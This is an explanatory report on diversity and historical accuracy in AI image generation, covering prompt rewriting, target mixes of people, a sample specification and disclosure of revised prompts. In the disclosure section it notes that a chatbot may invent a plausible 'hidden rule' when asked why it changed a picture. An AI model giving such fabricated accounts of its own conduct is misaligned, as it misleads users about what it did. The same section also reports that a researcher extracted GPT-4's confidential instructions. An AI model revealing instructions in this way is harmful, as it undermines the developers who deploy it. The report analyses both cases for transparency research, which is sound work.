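| With recalled facts | 66.09 | 60.89 | 80.22 | 78.08 |
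| With retrieved facts | 68.55 | 69.46 | 77.50 | 79.25 |

The 71.68 comes from the row that is probably a copying error, but the comparisons between the three repairs don't depend on it. Retrieved facts beat step-by-step reasoning in every column, by 3.7 to 7.5 points. Recalled facts worked well for gender but not reliably for race, where they did worse than plain reasoning under one instruction. Even with retrieval, the pictures showed about one racial group too many on average.

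Wan and colleagues explain that reasoning alone was not enough because the language model had no instruction to put facts ahead of diversity. It could correctly infer that only men took part in an event, then follow the diversity instruction and plan how to change that.

The retrieval result probably overstates how well the method works. The system searched Wikipedia with the same kind of queries the team had used to build the benchmark's answers, and GPT-4o interpreted the passages in both cases. An ordinary user's request might not match the available documents as well. The benchmark also contains only historical events, so it doesn't test whether the system would still vary the people in pictures of "a doctor".

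### Letting a language model decide

Friedrich and colleagues tested open and constrained requests together. They gave Llama 3, an openly available language model, a sentence describing the face of the person requested, with gaps for gender and ancestry. The model filled the gaps several times for each request, and the researchers chose the attributes by majority vote. They then applied these attributes in Stable Diffusion 3.5, either by rewriting the prompt or by leaving it unchanged and guiding image generation.

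Rewriting had the highest precision and recall of all the systems compared, including Adobe's Firefly. Context-aware guidance came second on precision, well ahead of guidance that picked attributes at random. Both methods also produced a much wider range of people than the unmodified model. On these 60 requests, at least, a fairly small language model could distinguish those that should vary, such as "professor", from those that should not, such as "pope", well enough to improve variety without losing accuracy.

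Taking the majority of several answers reduces random errors but makes consistent errors more frequent. If a model gives a particular answer 70% of the time, that answer will be the majority among five independent answers 84% of the time, whether it is correct or a stereotype.

A related method, FairPro, uses a language model to check each prompt for demographic assumptions and write instructions for that prompt, instead of using one fixed set. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), which introduces FairPro, found that fixed instructions could push a neutral prompt towards particular groups before the image model generated an image.

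### FairImagen and the medieval blacksmith

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, edit the prompt's embeddings and leave its words alone. They start with example prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and find the directions in which the groups' embeddings differ. A projection then removes most of that difference while keeping as much of the other meaning as it can. Because this alone tends to produce oddly neutral faces, they add a random push back towards one group:

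E″ = E′ + ε · δ · ν_g

E′ is the embedding after the projection, ν_g is the direction of group g, δ is a strength drawn from the example prompts, and ε sets how much of this to add.

Across 100 occupations, the method raised the gender fairness score from 0.167 to 0.560. With two groups, the score is twice the rarer group's share, so the rarer sex rose from about 8% to 28% of the people shown. Writing a sex into each prompt by hand scored higher, at 0.732.

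The team then tried the historical prompts "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". FairImagen still drew mostly men, while the handwritten prompts produced some women. Fu and colleagues conclude that FairImagen keeps a gender association when the context justifies it.

This test is too easy to support that conclusion, because the unmodified model also drew mostly men and a method that did nothing would have passed. FairImagen has no access to historical facts, and a strong stereotype can look the same in an embedding as a real rule. The researchers also found that their edited embedding for "firefighter" kept some male characteristics because men dominated the example prompts. This remaining bias could help explain the male popes. The researchers acknowledge that the method may work less well on prompts with strong historical or cultural ties.

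The blacksmith example differs from the other two. The papacy and the French crown excluded women by rule, but women did work in some medieval trades, including as widows who continued to run the family workshop. Fu and colleagues say that the female smiths contradict historical facts, but rely on what the prompt "traditionally" implies and cite no record of who worked at forges.

A single picture of a woman at a medieval forge is plausible, but a set in which half the smiths are women is not. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of smiths were women. A system that drew women at that rate would produce no women in 54% of sets of 20 pictures, so an all-male set wouldn't be evidence of a fault. It would be a mistake, though, for the system to treat "nearly always men" as "always men" and never draw a woman smith.

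### When an attribute is tangled up with the meaning

Other words in a prompt can be associated with a group without specifying it. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, AAAI 2026) reported that methods that balance pictures of "an assistant" can fail on "an assistant wearing a pink hat". The hat doesn't determine the assistant's sex, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 associates pink with women.

For chief executives, one method's imbalance score (0 means equal shares) rose from 0.04 to 0.61 when the prompt also described clothing or an object. But across all the occupations tested, its average rose only from 0.68 to 0.73, and another method's hardly changed. Both methods were already failing on many plain prompts, so the extra words explain only some of the failures. A third method kept the sexes balanced with or without the extra words, but its pictures matched the prompts poorly in both cases.

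Removing a gender association can also remove the person from the image. When Li and colleagues removed the "woman" direction from "an assistant" and "a pink hat" together, the model drew a hat with nobody wearing it. They suggest that "woman" and "human" overlap so much in the embedding that removing one weakens the other. They tested modern occupations, but a uniform or a court dress could plausibly have the same effect in a historical scene. A rewriter avoids this problem because it can add "male" or "female" without changing the rest of the sentence.

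### Checking a rewrite before using it

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) adds a check after the rewriting step. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt with help from a database of about 1,200 statements on stereotypes and cultures. The system accepts the new prompt only if it passes two tests. GPT-4o must score it at least 0.75 for fairness and cultural fit, and its embedding must have a similarity of at least 0.80 to the original:

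sim(p, p₀) = e(p) · e(p₀) / ( ‖e(p)‖ ‖e(p₀)‖ ) ≥ 0.80

Here p₀ is the user's prompt, p is the rewrite, and e turns a text into an embedding. If the rewrite fails, GPT-4o rewrites the prompt again, up to five times. If every attempt fails, the published algorithm returns the last one. Returning the user's original prompt would be safer.

Similarity of meaning is also a weak test of factual accuracy. "The signers of the Declaration of Independence" and "a diverse group of signers of the Declaration of Independence" differ by only a few words, but those words make the picture false. The system preserves attributes that the user states, as in "a female nurse", but it has no rule for attributes known only from history. It would treat a request for the signers as neutral and aim for equal shares of every group.

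The researchers tested it on 100 prompts about occupations. This is how far the racial mix was from equal shares before and after, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (lower is more even):

| Image generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| Zimage | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Stable Diffusion Lightning | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.67 | 0.75 |
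| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5-image | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The method helped the four most skewed generators but made the other four, all from Google and OpenAI, less balanced. (The two OpenAI models have identical figures on every metric, so one set may be a copying error.) The researchers suspect that the refined prompts can conflict with diversity measures already built into a generator. They also list as a limitation that GPT-4o evaluates its own work.

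### Hard cases

Some groups were more mixed than popular images suggest. Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark, DivBench, lists "conquistador", "samurai" and "suffragette" among the requests that determine the race of the person shown. But Juan Garrido, who was born in Africa, took part in the Spanish conquest of Mexico, and Sophia Duleep Singh, the daughter of an Indian maharaja, campaigned as a suffragette in Britain. A system that treats these labels as facts will add the usual race to every such prompt, removing the accurate exceptions that might otherwise appear occasionally. If the benchmark's label for "conquistador" is "Western", it would also count a picture of Garrido as over-diversification.

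When a group has rare exceptions, a system needs to decide how often to vary a trait, not just whether to vary it. Of the 45 people who have been US president, one was Black. A generator could reflect this by drawing a Black president about once in 45 pictures, much as intent-aware search weights each meaning of a query by its probability. But a user who types "a US president" may want an invented one for a film set in 2050, who could be of any race or sex. The procedure therefore has to work out which people the user means before it looks up any facts.

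A system needs a fourth outcome, "unknown", alongside stated, settled and open, for cases where the record is sparse or disputed. Yasuke, an African man, served the Japanese warlord Oda Nobunaga, but people still argue over whether his position made him a samurai. Language models are unreliable on such disputes. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that models' answers on contested topics differed between Romanian, Hungarian and Russian, changed with the format of the question, and varied between identical runs. Taking the majority answer from several runs would reduce the last kind of variation, but two users who asked for the same scene in different languages could still get scenes based on different historical claims.

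Deliberate fiction is easier to handle when the user says so. If a request asks for a Black woman as George Washington, the wording takes precedence and the system has nothing to look up. A request for the founders "as in the musical *Hamilton*" requires the system to look up the show's casting, which put Black and Latino actors in most of the leading roles. Requests are harder to handle when the user doesn't say whether the subject is fictional. "A witch" may mean a fairy-tale character or somebody on trial in the 17th century. DivBench treats the word as determining sex, although European courts also tried men for witchcraft.

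Many requests mix real and invented elements. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) describes a system with a gate, a step that decides whether a request needs outside facts. In one example, a user asks for Yang Chaoyue, a present-day Chinese celebrity, working in a field in the 1970s. The system searches for her likeness, period clothing and farm tools, chooses three reference pictures and writes a longer prompt that rules out modern objects. *Unify-Agent* (2026) works similarly for real people, looking up biographical details and then historical portraits. This approach suits named individuals because a search can usually show what they looked like.

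Invented people at a real event are a harder case. In a picture of Washington's inauguration in New York in 1789, the historical facts determine how Washington should look, but they leave individual faces in the crowd open and limit only the overall mix. The city had many Black residents, free and enslaved, and about half its people were women. A varied crowd would therefore be more accurate than a crowd of white men, but equal shares of every racial group would be inaccurate. A method that applies one correction to the whole scene would change Washington along with the crowd. The person-by-person steering of Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön could leave him unchanged if an earlier step marked him as fixed.

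### Do a model's stereotypes become the facts?

Estimates of past populations can be wrong, and the risk is greatest when the system relies on a language model's memory. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared estimates from four models with real statistics. The average error was 4.83 percentage points for Llama 3.2, 6.93 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.66 for Qwen 2.5, all larger than GPT-4o's. Errors of that size matter little for a majority, but they can make a group that made up 5% of a trade seem to have been absent. The comparisons covered only gender and continent, in education, farming and work, where good statistics exist, and nobody has comparable figures for most medieval trades.

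Newer models are much more accurate about history, but their accuracy varies by topic. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues gave eight leading models the Polish school-leaving exam in history (*Lost in Historical Time?*, 2026). The models scored near the maximum but did consistently worse on Polish history than on world history, and some answers put things in the wrong period. A rewriter built on such a model would probably handle requests about the signers of the Declaration well, and requests about a provincial assembly in Poland less well.

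Retrieval helps, and Wang and colleagues recommend it for questions that facts can settle. But *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, warns that the written record is a biased sample of what people did, and that students cannot easily check whether a model's account of a period is accurate or a caricature. If few documents mention women at the forge, a search may return only men, and the system will record as a sourced fact that only men worked there.

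Even an accurate gate would treat some stereotypes as facts, because open requests are probably far more common than constrained ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests for people are constrained, and the gate sorts 95% of each kind correctly. It would label about 48 constrained requests and about 48 open ones as constrained, so half of the requests with that label would be open. The system would add the language model's own assumptions to the prompts for the open ones as if history required them, for example by making "a surgeon" a white man.

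## Which mix of people should an open request return, and how should the rule be written?

When a request doesn't specify sex or race, the system needs a target distribution to draw from. Workforce statistics describe who does a job, but they don't determine whether pictures of the job should have the same mix. OpenAI reported in 2025 how varied ChatGPT's pictures of people were, and added that the figures did not imply a single correct balance of sex or race.

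The possible mixes differ widely for a request such as "a nurse". Women hold nearly nine in ten nursing jobs in the US, and the table below uses 88%. The 98% share of women for an unmodified generator is an assumption, but a plausible one, since an early version of Stable Diffusion drew every flight attendant as a woman. The 30% share for countering the stereotype is also only an illustration.

| Policy | Women's share of pictures | Distance from the US share | Chance that four pictures show only women |
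|---|---|---|---|
| Match US statistics | 88% | 0 points | 60% |
| Halfway between US statistics and equal shares | 69% | 19 points | 23% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 38 points | 6% |
| Counter the stereotype | 30% | 58 points | 1% |
| Leave the default alone | 98% | 10 points | 92% |

On these figures, the unmodified generator is closer to the real workforce than equal shares would be. For doctors, equal shares would be closer, missing women's real share by 11 points, compared with 32 for the generator in the Bloomberg study.

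### The case for and against each policy

Matching the statistics gives viewers an accurate idea of who does a job, and anyone can check the target against a published source. But someone has to choose which population to match. The share of women among nurses is lower in parts of Africa and the Middle East than in the US. In a country where it was 65%, a set of four matched pictures would show only women 18% of the time, compared with 60% using the US share. OpenAI wants open requests to eventually produce people who suit the user's location. That would help a clinic making a poster for its own patients, but not a charity in Oslo illustrating a report on Kenya.

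Some statistics also record how institutions have treated people. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, April 2026) rejects US arrest records as a target for "a person suspected of a crime" because arrests partly reflect policing patterns. A generator that matched those records would repeat any unfairness in them.

Equal shares need no statistics, and they give a user from a small group a good chance of seeing somebody like themselves. But the result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. With four groups (white, Black, Asian and Latino), a quarter of the people shown are Asian. With FairFace's seven groups, three of which are Asian (East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian), the share would rise to 43%, even though nobody had decided to show more Asian people.

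People who favour countering stereotypes argue that pictures can influence who feels welcome in a job. Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, write that a greater presence of people with marginalised identities can increase feelings of belonging and acceptance. A boy who sees male nurses may be more likely to consider nursing. But a generator that drew women as 30% of nurses would make them look like a minority in a profession they dominate. The research linking biased pictures to implicit bias is a reason to avoid exaggerated skews, but it doesn't show that a reversed skew works better than an accurate mix.

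A developer who leaves the model's default mix unchanged can't cause the kind of error Gemini made in 2024, and doesn't have to defend a hidden target. But the default also results from choices about training data, and it can be hard to justify. Nizam and Davis measured skin tone in pictures from Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion, on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). For high-status occupations such as judge and surgeon, 69% of the people were type II and fewer than 2% were types V or VI. For low-status occupations such as janitor, more than 48% were types V or VI. Pictures of criminal suspects skewed towards dark skin, while over 80% of the people in pictures of smiling or friendly people had light skin, a pattern that no workforce statistic can justify.

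One advantage of letting users choose the mix is that they know what the picture is for. An advertiser may want an even mix of nurses, while a labour economist may want an accurate one. But most people who type "a nurse" will never specify a mix, so the system still needs a default. Other people also see the picture, and Nizam and Davis warn that people could use declared targets to exclude groups.

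### Setting limits instead of a single target

A developer doesn't have to commit to one number. Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Google Research, define diversity as closeness to a target distribution over characteristics that affect people's power in society, such as race and gender. Their formula allows a lower and an upper limit for each group a:

presence(a) = f( share of a, lower limit, upper limit )

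In the simplest version, each group's score is 1 if its share reaches the lower limit and 0 if it doesn't. The designer then combines the groups' scores by taking the lowest, the highest or the average.

For male nurses in the US, the lower limit could be their real share, 12%. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. For pictures of nurses, that rule would put the lower limit at about 10%. An upper limit of 50% would rule out reversing the stereotype. People who disagree about whether 12% or 50% of the nurses should be men can still agree that 2% is too few.

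The share of each group in a set of pictures doesn't show how the pictures portray people. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, image results for "construction worker" included several genders and skin colours, but the men appeared in realistic modern scenes, while the women and other people appeared as toys, clip art, historical nostalgia or passive onlookers. They therefore define a second quantity, inclusion, which measures how well a picture represents a particular viewer. It runs from −1, when the viewer finds the picture stereotypical, to 1, when it represents them well.

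In their worked example, a 70-year-old woman with skin of type VI searches for "scientist". There are three pictures, all of women, and the system can show two. Each picture gets a score for how closely it matches her on sex, skin type and age:

| Picture | Sex | Skin type | Age | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
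| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

A utilitarian rule, which Mitchell and colleagues trace to John Stuart Mill, picks the pair with the highest average score, pictures 1 and 3. An egalitarian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, picks the pair whose worst score is highest, pictures 1 and 2. People who agree on every measurement can therefore choose different pictures. Neither pair varies in sex, so a set can suit one viewer well and still be narrow.

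The team also asked online workers to compare sets of stock photographs for eight occupations, including nursing, and kept 491 valid responses. Sets designed to be both diverse and inclusive won the most comparisons on both qualities. Men tended to rate the sets that were diverse but not inclusive as more inclusive than diverse, while women rated them about equally on both. This suggests that people's ideas of diversity and inclusion overlap and that judgements vary between viewers. The results don't establish what share of the nurses shown should be men, because participants rated diversity and inclusion and weren't asked which mix a search should return.

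### Letting the user declare the target

Nizam and Davis built a system that lets the user set the target explicitly, as equal shares, the figures for a particular country or the world, or any other mix. GPT-4o then supplies the relevant groups and their shares, along with its sources and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In one example, for a doctor, it gives 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82.

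The system multiplies each group's share by the number of pictures and rounds the result to get a quota. It then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and generates that group's quota. In a set of 50, the shares above give 27 white, 10 Asian, 3 Black and 10 other doctors. In a set of four they give 2, 1, 0 and 1, so a user who always asks for four pictures will never see a Black doctor. If the system instead chose each doctor's group at random, weighted by the same shares, about 21% of sets of four would include at least one Black doctor.

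Some requests, such as "a happy person", have no population statistics. For these, GPT-4o must return a confidence of 0. When the confidence is too low or the data are missing, the system uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick types, about 16.7% each, unless the user has set a different fallback. It saves the original prompt, the target, the confidence score and the sources, so that someone can later compare the pictures with what the user asked for.

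#### Results

The researchers measure the gap between the pictures and the declared target as

error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the observed share of skin-tone group i and qᵢ its target share. They merge the six types into light, medium and dark, so equal shares means a third each. If every person had light skin, the error would be 0.67. A split of 50% light, 30% medium and 20% dark gives 0.05.

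They generated 6,600 pictures with Realistic Vision for 30 occupations and six other prompts, using 50 pictures for each occupation and setting. The table compares their equal-shares setting with FairDiffusion and two other earlier methods. EntiGen adds fixed phrases to the prompt, and ITI-GEN learns from reference photographs. Nurses belong to the moderate-status group:

| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
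|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| Nizam and Davis | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

Their method had the lowest error for high-status and low-status jobs, but FairDiffusion did better in the group that includes nurses. EntiGen and ITI-GEN made the results worse by producing too many dark-skinned people. Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the image model responds strongly to descriptions of dark skin and hardly at all to descriptions of light skin.

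The equal-shares setting cut the average error by 69% to 91% on three other image models (SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 2). The fallback for prompts without statistics also worked well. In pictures of criminal suspects, each of the six skin types came within two percentage points of its target.

The published error of 0.179 for the original high-status pictures looks too low. If at least 69% of the people in those pictures had light skin and fewer than 2% had dark skin, the error must have been at least 0.22. Correcting it would make the improvement larger. The percentage improvements printed for DALL·E 2's three status groups also don't match the errors beside them, although the overall average does.

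#### Ancestry in the prompt, skin tone in the measurement

For occupations, the target is set in groups such as "White" and "Asian", but the software measures skin tone. Equal shares of four ancestries don't produce equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin, because people of the same ancestry vary in skin tone. The table above therefore measures distance from a target the system was not given. Nizam and Davis accept that ancestry groups and skin tones don't correspond, and claim only that changing the target moves skin tones in a predictable direction. The fallback results are better evidence of accuracy, since the target and the measurement both use skin types.

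A stress test shows that ancestry corresponds only roughly to skin tone in the generated images. When the target for high-status jobs was 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% white and 5% Asian people, 86% of the people generated had type VI skin, the darkest, and none had type IV or V. Many Black and Indian people have type IV or V skin. The image model apparently turned ancestry words into extremes of skin tone, so images can meet a target for groups and still show little variety within them.

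Nizam and Davis also did not test the target that many users would choose, one that simply matches GPT-4o's statistics. They tested equal shares, the stress test and an intermediate target halfway between equal shares and those statistics. The intermediate target gave 48% light, 26% medium and 26% dark skin for high-status jobs, which was between the default and equal shares, as intended.

GPT-4o's figures can be wrong, and a confidence of 0.82 is only the model's own estimate. A cited source helps if somebody checks it. The researchers didn't measure whether an ancestry word changed the clothes or background, as the word "Japanese" had changed a park in OpenAI's early tests. They also didn't study how ordinary users would set a target, which is the main practical question because the system depends on users to set one.

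### Published rules at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from developers who build on the models, then those from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing. When a user's intent is unclear, the model should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate.

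OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places truthfulness above the guidelines. It lets context change tone or style but requires an explicit instruction to change the model's commitment to the facts, because a change of factual stance should be visible to everyone involved.

Applying these general rules to pictures takes some interpretation. The mix of people for "a nurse" fits the description of a guideline, because a mention of Nairobi earlier in the conversation should be enough to change it. The sex of the signers of the Declaration of Independence is a matter of truthfulness, so only explicit wording should change it. That matches OpenAI's 2025 policy of drawing a historically inaccurate founding father when a user specifies one. The *Model Spec* also says that localisation must not override anything above a guideline, except to comply with the law. OpenAI could therefore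 adapt the mix of nurses to the user's country, as it hopes to, but not the sex of the signers.

In 2025, OpenAI tested the factual part of this policy with prompts it considered settled, such as "the founding fathers", and checked whether the people shown had the expected attributes. They did 97% of the time with ChatGPT's then-new image generator, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. OpenAI called the test saturated, meaning it left little room for improvement, although 3% of the results were still wrong. OpenAI's safety document for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives no comparable figure.

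Google's rules for Gemini are looser. *Our approach to the Gemini app* makes following the user's directions the top priority and distinguishes informational prompts, which call for factual answers, from creative ones, which call for imagination. That distinction would help with the prompt "a Roman legionary" if Gemini could tell whether that prompt was informational or creative. Google also wants Gemini to avoid assumptions about a user's intent. In a conversation, Gemini can present several views or ask a question, but it can't draw one nurse without assuming a sex and a skin colour.

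Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* prohibit factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. A picture of a Black soldier in the German army of 1943 would probably not break that rule. The guidelines don't cover attributes that a user doesn't specify, so the user can't tell from them whether twenty pictures of white nurses would be a fault or the intended result.

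A more capable model would still need a written rule. OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed instructions in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but that it can't determine which trade-offs between values people should accept. Even with an exact count of male nurses, a model may have no basis for choosing whether 12% or 50% of the nurses it shows should be men.

### A sample specification

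The specification below puts these ideas in order. It assumes a service for users in the US, and it applies to each person and each attribute separately.

1. Follow what the user says about a person, even if it contradicts history. Don't change any other attribute because of it.
2. If the request refers to a person, group or event whose make-up reliable sources settle, show that make-up.
3. If the request or conversation gives a place, period or fictional world, choose people who fit it, including minorities known to have been there.
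4. Otherwise, choose at random from the declared default, which is halfway between published US figures and equal shares. Use equal shares if no reliable figures exist, or if the figures mainly reflect how institutions treated people. Choose ancestry once for people described as close relatives.
5. If the evidence or the user's meaning is unclear, draw the best-supported version and state the assumption. If no version is clearly best supported, return labelled alternatives, or ask when only one picture is wanted.

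The halfway point in rule 4 is a value judgement. For nurses, it keeps women in a clear majority, at 69%, and still includes at least one man in 77% of sets of four pictures. It also falls between the two targets that most people would find easiest to defend. A developer who cares more about accuracy could use the US figures alone without changing the other rules, and a textbook publisher who builds on the service could set a different default for its own readers. Whichever number is chosen, the specification should state it so that testers can measure against it and critics can object to it.

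Rule 4 uses random choice instead of fixed quotas because many users ask for only one picture. Rule 5 requires a model that can return more than one version. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, can already generate several images from a single prompt.

### Six requests

| Request | Sex | Race or ancestry | Rules used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | Woman 69% of the time | Halfway between US figures and equal shares | 4 |
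| A male nurse in Nairobi | Man | Nearly always Black | 1 for sex, 3 for race |
| The nurses Florence Nightingale took to Scutari in 1854 | Women | White | 2 |
| Florence Nightingale as a Black man on a starship | Man | Black | 1 |
| Cleopatra | Woman | Mainly Greek, with a note on the uncertainty | 2 for sex, 5 for ancestry |
| A smiling person | Equal shares | Equal shares | 4 |

The Nairobi request specifies a male nurse, and the city narrows his likely ancestry. Kenya also has citizens of Indian and European descent, so the system should occasionally draw such a nurse. Without rule 3, the system would apply the American default and draw a large share of the nurses as white.

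A small change of wording can change which rule applies to a request. Nightingale's party consisted of women from Britain, so the third request leaves nothing to vary. But "a woman nursing British soldiers in the Crimean War" describes a wider group. It includes Mary Seacole, a Jamaican woman of mixed ancestry who applied to join the official nurses, was turned down, and travelled to Crimea on her own. Rule 3 allows a system to draw someone like her occasionally, but not in half of the pictures.

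The starship request deliberately recasts Nightingale, and the user has already specified both attributes. The system can look up her lamp or uniform to make the character recognisable, but it must not use her biography to correct the user. An invented future has no recorded population, so the system uses the declared default for the mix of any other crew members unless the user describes that world further.

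Cleopatra's father came from a Macedonian Greek dynasty, but the surviving sources don't identify her mother with certainty, and people have argued that she had Egyptian or other African ancestry on that side. Most historians think she was mainly Greek, so under rule 5 the system draws her that way and adds a short note about her mother. Showing several ancestries in equal shares would give every theory the same weight regardless of the evidence. If the user asks for Cleopatra as a Black woman, rule 1 applies, and the system draws her as requested without settling the dispute.

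For the smiling person, equal shares by race may look odd to a user in a country where nearly everybody has the same ancestry. That user can name the country, in which case rule 3 applies, or describe the person directly. The default is only a starting point for people who haven't said what they want, and any number the developer picks will suit some of them badly.

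## How can users and outsiders see what was changed?

A specification tells people what a system is meant to do with a request. Finding out what it actually did takes other information, and a provider can release several kinds:

| What the provider exposes | What people can learn from it | What they still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Revised prompt | The words the image model received for one picture | Why the rewriter chose them, or whether a later step changed the people again |
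| Standing instructions | The rule the rewriter is supposed to follow | Whether it follows the rule |
| Target distribution | The mix the developer wants | Whether the pictures match it |
| A switch that turns rewriting off | The effect of rewriting, if someone compares enough pictures | Which instruction caused the effect |
| Test results | How often errors occur | Whether a particular picture contains one |

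*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that in December 2023 Derek Leben got GPT-4 to reveal instructions for describing people in images. They required the model to specify gender and ancestry, and to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability".

A month later, a developer complained about DALL·E 3's rewrite of a request about a child named Kate cooking with friends. The revised prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. If a program had picked each child's ancestry independently and at random from those five groups, all five would have differed only about 4% of the time (5!/5⁵). The rewriter may have been spreading ancestries across the group instead. One complaint can't establish that, because people tend to post striking cases and the developer's version of DALL·E 3 may have had different instructions.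 A large set of revised prompts could establish it, which the instructions alone could not.

### Who can see the revised prompt

People mostly need to write code to see how their prompts were revised. Urman and colleagues report that providers return revised prompts through their programming interfaces but don't show them on their web pages. They also report that users typically can't turn rewriting off.

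OpenAI returns the rewritten prompt to developers in a field called "revised_prompt", according to Popular AI. Developers can also skip the rewriter by sending a prompt straight to the image model, but ChatGPT users can't.

Google let developers turn off Imagen's prompt rewriter, but the Gemini models that replace Imagen may not have a separate rewriter to turn off or a revised prompt to return.

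Even when users can see a rewritten prompt, they may find it hard to check. DALL·E 3 and Imagen returned every revised prompt in English, whatever language Urman and colleagues used in their requests, while GPT Image returned 52.6% of its rewrites in languages other than English. A Finnish speaker would have had to read English to check DALL·E 3's changes. The revised prompt also can't show changes that a developer makes through guidance or shifted embeddings.

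### Why a chatbot's explanation is weak evidence

Users who can't see the revised prompt often ask the chatbot what it did. The chatbot writes its answer the way it writes everything else, by producing words that are likely to follow from the conversation. A user who asks "What hidden rule made you add a Black Viking?" assumes that a rule exists, and the chatbot can easily write a convincing one. Its training data probably includes news stories about Gemini, which would make this easier.

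The chatbot may also lack the information, because a separate language model may rewrite the prompt using instructions that never appear in the conversation. If the chatbot does have those instructions, its developer may have told it to keep them confidential.

Chatbots sometimes reproduce real instructions, so a leaked text is worth checking. The text is more credible if several people get the same wording in separate conversations without suggesting it. A tester can then compare the text with what the system does. If a leaked rule gives five ancestries equal odds, each should appear about 20 times in 100 revised prompts that each describe one person, and a count below 12 or above 28 would be surprising.

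A genuine copy of the instructions can also go out of date quickly. Leben and Vincent Conitzer, who published an account of the extracted instructions in February 2024, reported that the ancestry rule had disappeared within a month.

### Arguments for and against disclosure

Users can't correct a change they don't know about. Popular AI cites a study, summarised by Microsoft Research, in which 1,891 participants used more than 18,000 prompts to try to reproduce a target image. Automatic prompt rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58%. The study didn't test diversity rules or whether seeing the rewrite helped, and a later version found that rewriting helps with some tasks and harms others. Still, someone who wants a particular picture has good reason to want to see what the system added.

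Outsiders also need access to the rewrites. Urman and colleagues could not have audited a company that hid them. When disclosure is voluntary, the more open companies are therefore exposed to more criticism. Requiring all providers to disclose their rewrites would remove this disadvantage.

Developers can reasonably object that publishing instructions helps people get round them. This is a serious problem for rules about sexual or violent pictures, but much less so for a rule about which people to show as nurses. A user who learns the default mix can ask for a different nurse, which OpenAI already allows. A developer could publish its instructions about depicting people and withhold its safety rules, although outsiders would then have to trust that it hadn't left out anything relevant.

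Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, than its instructions about people. OpenAI published a set of instructions for rewriting prompts in its DALL·E 3 paper. A rival might learn more from a large collection of revised prompts, which it could use to train a similar rewriter, but Urman and colleagues have already released the thousands they collected.

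The last common worry is clutter, since few people making a birthday card want to read a long revised prompt for every picture. A one-line notice with a link to the full text would solve most of this problem.

Disclosure can also give false reassurance. Baum and Villasenor found that DALL·E 3's pictures can lack variety even when the revised prompt asks for a "diverse" group. A provider that publishes its rewrites should also publish test results.

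### What the US government asks of its suppliers

The US government requires some disclosure from companies that sell it AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. Its first example is a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits Google's Gemini. The order attributes the changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, whereas Google attributed them to a failure to exempt such requests.

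The order covers federal purchases only. Three later documents put it into practice:

| Document | Accuracy | Neutrality | Disclosure of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Models must be truthful and prioritise historical accuracy when users want facts | Developers must not encode ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them | Vendors can disclose the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents |
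| Budget office memo, December 2025 | Same principle | Same principle | Agencies may ask for system prompts, but the required minimum doesn't include them |
| General Services Administration (GSA) clause, October 2026 | Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" | No general ban on ideological judgments, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | Contractors provide documentation and testing methods on request |
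| Pentagon guidance, October 2026 | Applies the order's principle | Applies the order's principle | Each buyer chooses requirements from adaptable templates |

The order defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses". The definition therefore covers chatbots and language models that rewrite prompts, but not an image model on its own, even though the order's first example is about pictures.

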